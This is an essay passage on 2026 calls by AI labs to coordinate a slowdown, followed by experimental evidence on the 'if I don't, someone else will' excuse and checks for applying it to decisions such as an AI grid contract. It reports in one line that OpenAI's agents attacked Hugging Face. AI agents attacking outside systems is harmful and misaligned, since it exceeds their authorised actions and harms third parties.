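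In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The published version lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

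The letter doesn't commit the companies to anything, but John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing it anyway. He said it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This matters a lot in a stag hunt, because each hunter has to want the stag, know that the others want it, and know that they know the same about him. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

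OpenAI's leaders moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs absurd for anyone who understood the stakes. In these statements, neither man said what OpenAI would do if Anthropic or Google slowed down.

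Amodei's plan, published a few days later, comes closer to a conditional commitment. It has three steps.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

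The order makes sense because the evaluators in the first step could verify the promises in the second. But the second step describes what the industry should do without specifying what Anthropic will do if a particular rival agrees. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, with no general exception for dangerous products.

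According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the call within 24 hours, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. People who say that rivals never respond would not have predicted such a quick response. But agreeing that the industry should slow down commits nobody to anything until somebody specifies how much and by when. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

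At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into regulation.

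The companies have agreed to let more people inspect their work, but not to work more slowly. Karpf doubts that voluntary inspection will last once a lot of money is at stake. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limit how fast the frontier as a whole advances. A law that binds every American lab removes the domestic half of the replaceability argument, because no American lab could legally take the place of one that held back. Amodei says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has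 delayed some training. Such a delay shows rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up, but it would put more pressure on them if Anthropic also said what they could do to get it to extend the delay.

Trump has said he won't slow AI down, so a law may be a long way off. Sharpe suggests agreeing now on the warning signs that would justify a coordinated pause later, which asks less of companies that don't think the danger has arrived. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objected to this kind of patience, arguing that people who call an international halt unrealistic help make it unrealistic. This is true of any outcome that depends on what each party expects of the others. Shulman replied that campaigners should then ask for an international agreement rather than a pause by one country, which would make things worse if the agreement never came.

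A lab that wants to be believed could write something like this: "We will start no training run above a stated size before 1 September if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI make the same promise by 1 June. The same outside team will inspect all four of us, and if it finds that one has broken the promise, the others are released." The lab would have to show the terms to competition lawyers first, and perhaps ask the government for permission. It should also choose a condition that its rivals could meet. A promise to stop once every country has stopped would let a company go on racing for as long as it likes.

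## How the argument becomes an excuse

A developer who promises to stop only when every country has stopped may sincerely believe the replaceability argument, or may want to keep building. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, and the developer may too. Experimental economists use the term "replacement excuse" for justifying a selfish act with "if I don't do it, someone else will." They study it by letting people earn money at the expense of someone or something else.

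### Groups in which nobody is decisive

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each for agreeing to the killing of healthy young mice. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46 percent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6 percent of people took it, and the mice in all 16 groups died.

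Members who thought the other seven were unlikely to refuse were much more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues estimate from these beliefs that only about 9 percent of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. Eighteen percent of those who saw no chance that their refusal would matter still refused.

A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. About 40 percent of those deciding alone took €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58 percent in groups of eight. When the groups learned the result and chose again, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In other groups, members chose in turn and could see earlier members' choices. In the first round, about 95 percent took the money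 after someone had destroyed the group's donation, compared with 32 percent of those who found it intact.

The excuse was usually true, because the chance that all seven other members would refuse was about 0.2 percent in the first round of the charity experiment, which put p close to 1. Participants overestimated how decisive they were, and 87 observers who had no part in the decision made similar estimates. This is some evidence against the idea that people exaggerate their replaceability to suit themselves. The experiment also shows that a group can do something most of its members would refuse to do alone, even when they overestimate their influence.

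Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping the energy company Enron hide its losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

### Whether a social norm holds people back

If most people agree that an act is wrong, the excuse may have less effect. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that participants didn't use the replacement excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

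Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that people broke a norm they recognised. Their markets had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one kind of market each person could trade a single unit, and in another up to three. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. In the third kind, any trader could serve the whole market, so the others could make every trade that one person declined.

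| Market | Could one trader's refusal reduce the total? | Share who tried to trade for a tiny gain |
|---|---|---|
| One unit each | Yes | 16% |
| Three units each | Yes | 32% |
| No effective limit | No | 83% |

Participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but in the last one they traded as much as people who did not care about the vaccines at all would have.

A few unscrupulous traders could have produced this result by making most of the trades. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming markets only of people with middling moral views, who knew that the others were like them. These markets did no better. They also showed some traders selected results from earlier sessions, and those who were led to expect more activity from others became more active themselves, as we would expect if traders were using the replacement excuse.

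These experiments may not conflict, because Bartling and Özdemir did not study a trading market. A norm that restrains people in a simpler decision may stop restraining them when they watch others make one profitable trade after another. Repetition alone can also have an effect. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) re-examined a famous experiment on markets and mice and concluded that repeated play, rather than trading, had eroded people's morals. Ziegler and colleagues controlled for this by having a comparison group repeat its individual decisions as often as the traders traded.

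### What the excuse does to beliefs and blame

*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports an experiment by Holzmann and Alexander Danzer in which the excuse was put into words. They asked 2,408 German adults to choose between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions: an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Participants received the price difference if they chose the cheaper product (€25 for the flight), while choosing the lower-carbon one led to a donation that cut emissions. The researchers selected a fifth of the participants at random and carried out one choice for each.

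Some participants also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, and read similar statements about the shirt and the apples. Compared with people who read nothing extra, they were 6.7 points more likely to choose the flight and 7.2 points more likely to choose the ordinary shirt, with no clear effect for the apples. A third group read only neutral facts, such as that other people faced the same decision. The excuse did not raise selfish choices significantly more than these facts did, perhaps because people who know that others are waiting to buy can think of the excuse themselves.

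The replacement excuse raised people's estimates of how many others would choose the flight by 3.6 points, but had no clear effect on estimates for the other products. The excuse that the seat might otherwise stay empty had stronger effects. It made people 12.4 points more likely to choose the flight and also raised their estimates of how many others would fly, even though an empty seat suggests that fewer people want one. Holzmann thinks people may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their choices. AI companies can similarly argue that chips they have already bought, or a model they have already trained, would otherwise go unused.

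Correcting beliefs may not be enough to change behaviour. Participants had overestimated by 11 to 23 points how many others chose the dirtier products. One to two weeks later, the researchers told some of them the true figures and asked everyone to choose again, this time without money at stake. The correction made almost no difference to their choices.

Other people's judgements might also restrain someone tempted by the excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ran three experiments on how observers assign responsibility. In one example, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together in a village that has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors. Observers tend to hold the tailor most responsible for the ship, because the tailor would have been hardest to replace. They also consider how likely each possible replacement was to be available.

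These experiments covered only good outcomes and causal responsibility, so they don't establish that people blame a replaceable wrongdoer less. If they do, an easily replaceable engineer at a lab risks less harm to her reputation than the lab's chief executive does. She should also expect less credit for any good the lab does.

### From the laboratory to AI

We can learn little about AI from the percentages in these experiments. Most participants in Bonn were students with €10 at stake, and they knew exactly what would happen to the mice. Someone joining a frontier lab makes a decision that affects years of their life, can discuss it with colleagues, and usually expects to do some good there.

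The experiments also test only the weak form of the argument. Another participant who took the €10 would have killed the same mice in the same way, so nobody could claim that a substitute would do more harm. The strong form gives people an additional reason to act, which may be a good one, but they can also misjudge how much harm the substitute would do.

The pattern seems more likely than the numbers to carry over to AI. People who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone may go ahead when others can take their place, even while they think the act is wrong. AI also lacks a clear norm like the one that may have restrained Bartling and Özdemir's participants, since some people consider building frontier models reckless and others consider it a duty. Even if a norm against building them developed, the results from Ziegler's markets suggest that competition could still lead people to break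 it.

### Why the argument is easy to bend

In motivated reasoning, people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true, while feeling that they have weighed the evidence. Holzmann reviews research in which people used ambiguity, risk and convenient beliefs about others to justify selfish choices, and sometimes avoided information that would have made those choices harder to justify. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost a third of participants paid to make their own part in a questionable outcome less decisive, which gave them an excuse for it.

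The replaceability argument makes this easy, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. An engineer who declines a job may later hear whether the lab filled it. If she accepts, she will never learn who would have taken it instead, and she can go on believing that person would have been careless. The students in Bonn learned the group's result before they chose again and could earn a little money for correctly guessing the others' choices, but people at AI labs rarely get such feedback or payment for accurate guesses.

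People who make this argument can also be vague about who would replace them. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who as Britain's foreign secretary in 2016 opposed a motion to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia. He told members of parliament that "other Western countries" would happily take over the sales with far fewer scruples. A listener could have checked a claim about France or the United States, but finding that one of them was scrupulous would not have refuted a claim about "other Western countries", since Johnson could have meant a different one.

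People also usually gain pay or status by going ahead. The person who accepts the job, publishes the paper or approves the training run gets the salary, the citations or a lead over competitors, and the strong form of the argument lets them see the decision as a sacrifice for the public. The opposite bias is possible too, since someone who has publicly condemned a lab, or whose friends all have, may be too quick to decide that nobody would have taken its place.

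### Common errors

A common error is to discount the harm but count the good in full. Suppose an engineer expects her work to do 10 units of harm and 5 units of good, and thinks nine tenths of both would happen without her. She reduces the harm to 1, leaves the good at 5 and concludes she does 4 units of net good. If she applies the same discount to both, the good falls to 0.5 and she does 0.5 units of net harm.

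People are prone to this because they tend to overestimate their own share of joint work, a tendency found in research that Wu and Gerstenberg cite. Different discounts can still be correct. For example, she may count most of the good if it consists of donations that her replacement would not make. With these figures, she at least breaks even if a fifth or more of the good would not have happened without her, and she should be able to identify that part.

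Another error is to keep exaggerating how bad the rival is. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. This is one person's tentative impression, but Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, so he knew one of the rivals firsthand.

Competition may make rivals look worse than they are. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets became too pessimistic about the other traders' morals. They had watched others trade freely and apparently concluded that those people cared little about the vaccines, when many were responding to the same pressure. A lab that judges its rivals' values by how fast they race could make the same mistake.

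Raising the estimate of a rival's harm can reverse a decision even if nothing else changes. In the earlier example, you would do 80 units of harm and the substitute would do 100. If p is 0.7, refusing leaves an expected harm of 70, so it is better than acting. If fear of the rival raises the 100 to 130, refusing appears to leave 91, and acting looks better. An estimate of H_sub should therefore change only when there is new evidence about the rival, such as a safety test or a broken promise, and not because colleagues keep repeating that the rival is reckless.

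People also stop checking the premise once they have acted on it. An engineer who joined a lab in 2023 because one competitor looked reckless may still give that reason in 2026, even though the competitor has fallen behind and she now works on something else. By then she likes her colleagues and owns shares in the company. If the original reason no longer holds, she will easily think of another. The new reason may be good, but she needs to check it from the beginning.

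### Sincerity and bias

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good evidence that lab leaders sincerely fear AI, although many people who suspect the labs of making excuses say the leaders only pretend to, in order to advertise AI or obtain rules that shut out competitors. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. He also hired an adviser who suggested building a coalition of labs.

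I find this convincing about the fear. But a founder can be right that AI is dangerous and wrong that his company makes it less dangerous, and the second belief is the one that justifies building AI. The academics' answers support the first belief. Amodei formed that belief before he had anything to gain from it, but he has had to judge the second while running Anthropic, because it depends on what other labs would do without the company.

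Sincere fear of AI can even strengthen the bias. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and builds it anyway, badly needs to believe that the alternative is worse. The more he fears the technology, the more a careless rival frightens him, so his estimate of H_sub rises along with his need for a justification.

None of this refutes the argument, because someone with strong reasons to want a conclusion may still have reached the right one. The only way to find out is to check the estimates.

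### Five checks

These checks work best before the decision, while the answers can still change it.

1. Name the substitute, what they would do and by what date. Write it down before deciding.
2. Apply the same discount to the good you expect to do as to the harm, or explain why they should differ.
3. Write down what evidence would make you give up the argument.
4. Ask someone who gains nothing either way.
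5. Swap the names and ask whether you would accept the argument from a rival.

For the third check, nearly everyone's list should include a law or agreement that also stops the substitute. Someone who would hold back if others did too has a reason to welcome such a rule, so opposing every version of it is a warning sign, though not proof, because people can dislike a rule for other reasons. In another of Holzmann's experiments, some participants shared a market with a second buyer who could take whatever they left. Their support for a carbon price was about five points lower than that of participants who had a market to themselves, but only when the revenue would go to the state budget.

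For the fourth check, the adviser should see the facts without the company names and without being told which answer you prefer. The adviser shouldn't be a colleague with shares in the same company or a campaigner against it.

### The checks applied to a contract

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent to control part of its grid from 1 March. A manager at a frontier lab must decide whether to sign the contract, but the lab's tools for monitoring the agent won't be ready until June. She will get a bonus if the lab signs. Only one supplier can win, so signing would keep the other bidders out, which seldom happens in a race to build better models.

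In her first memo, she argues that a reckless supplier will take the contract if her lab declines it, and she puts the chance of that at 95 percent. She expects her lab's agent to do 100 units of harm but prevent 20 units from routine faults, for a net harm of 80. She puts the reckless supplier's harm at 150. Refusing therefore carries an expected harm of 0.95 × 150, or 142.5, so signing looks far better.

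When she tries to name the substitute, she finds that "somebody reckless" is Lab B, the only other bidder that meets the electricity company's requirements. She writes, "If we decline, Lab B will sign by 1 March." The electricity company has said it might postpone the project if only one bidder is left, so she lowers p to 0.7. Lab B's published safety tests are worse than her own lab's but better than she had assumed, so she lowers her estimate of its harm to 120. The expected harm from refusing is now 84, and signing is only slightly better.

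She then notices that she has subtracted the prevented faults from her own lab's total but not from Lab B's. Lab B's agent would prevent them too, so its net harm is 100. Refusing leaves 70, so it is now better than signing.

Under the third check, she writes that she would drop the argument if Lab B withdrew, or if the electricity company agreed to wait until June for the monitoring, though nobody at her lab has asked whether it would.

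For the fourth check, she sends the figures to a retired grid engineer who owns no shares in either lab. The engineer thinks her p is too low, because electricity companies rarely postpone a project this late, and suggests 0.85. Refusing would then leave 85 units and signing would again be better by 5, which shows that an adviser with no stake can strengthen the argument as well as weaken it.

Finally, she imagines Lab B's manager writing the same memo, but naming her lab as the reckless bidder. She would object that her lab would gladly wait until June if every bidder had to, and she realises that Lab B might say the same. She therefore asks the electricity company to move the start to June and to require monitoring from whoever wins.

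If it agrees, her argument for signing without monitoring fails under the condition she wrote down herself. If it refuses, signing is defensible on outcomes only if p is above 0.8, and the memo should say so. Because of the bonus, someone else should make the final decision. If the lab declines, she can check on 1 March whether Lab B has signed, and use the answer the next time someone tells her that a worse supplier is waiting.
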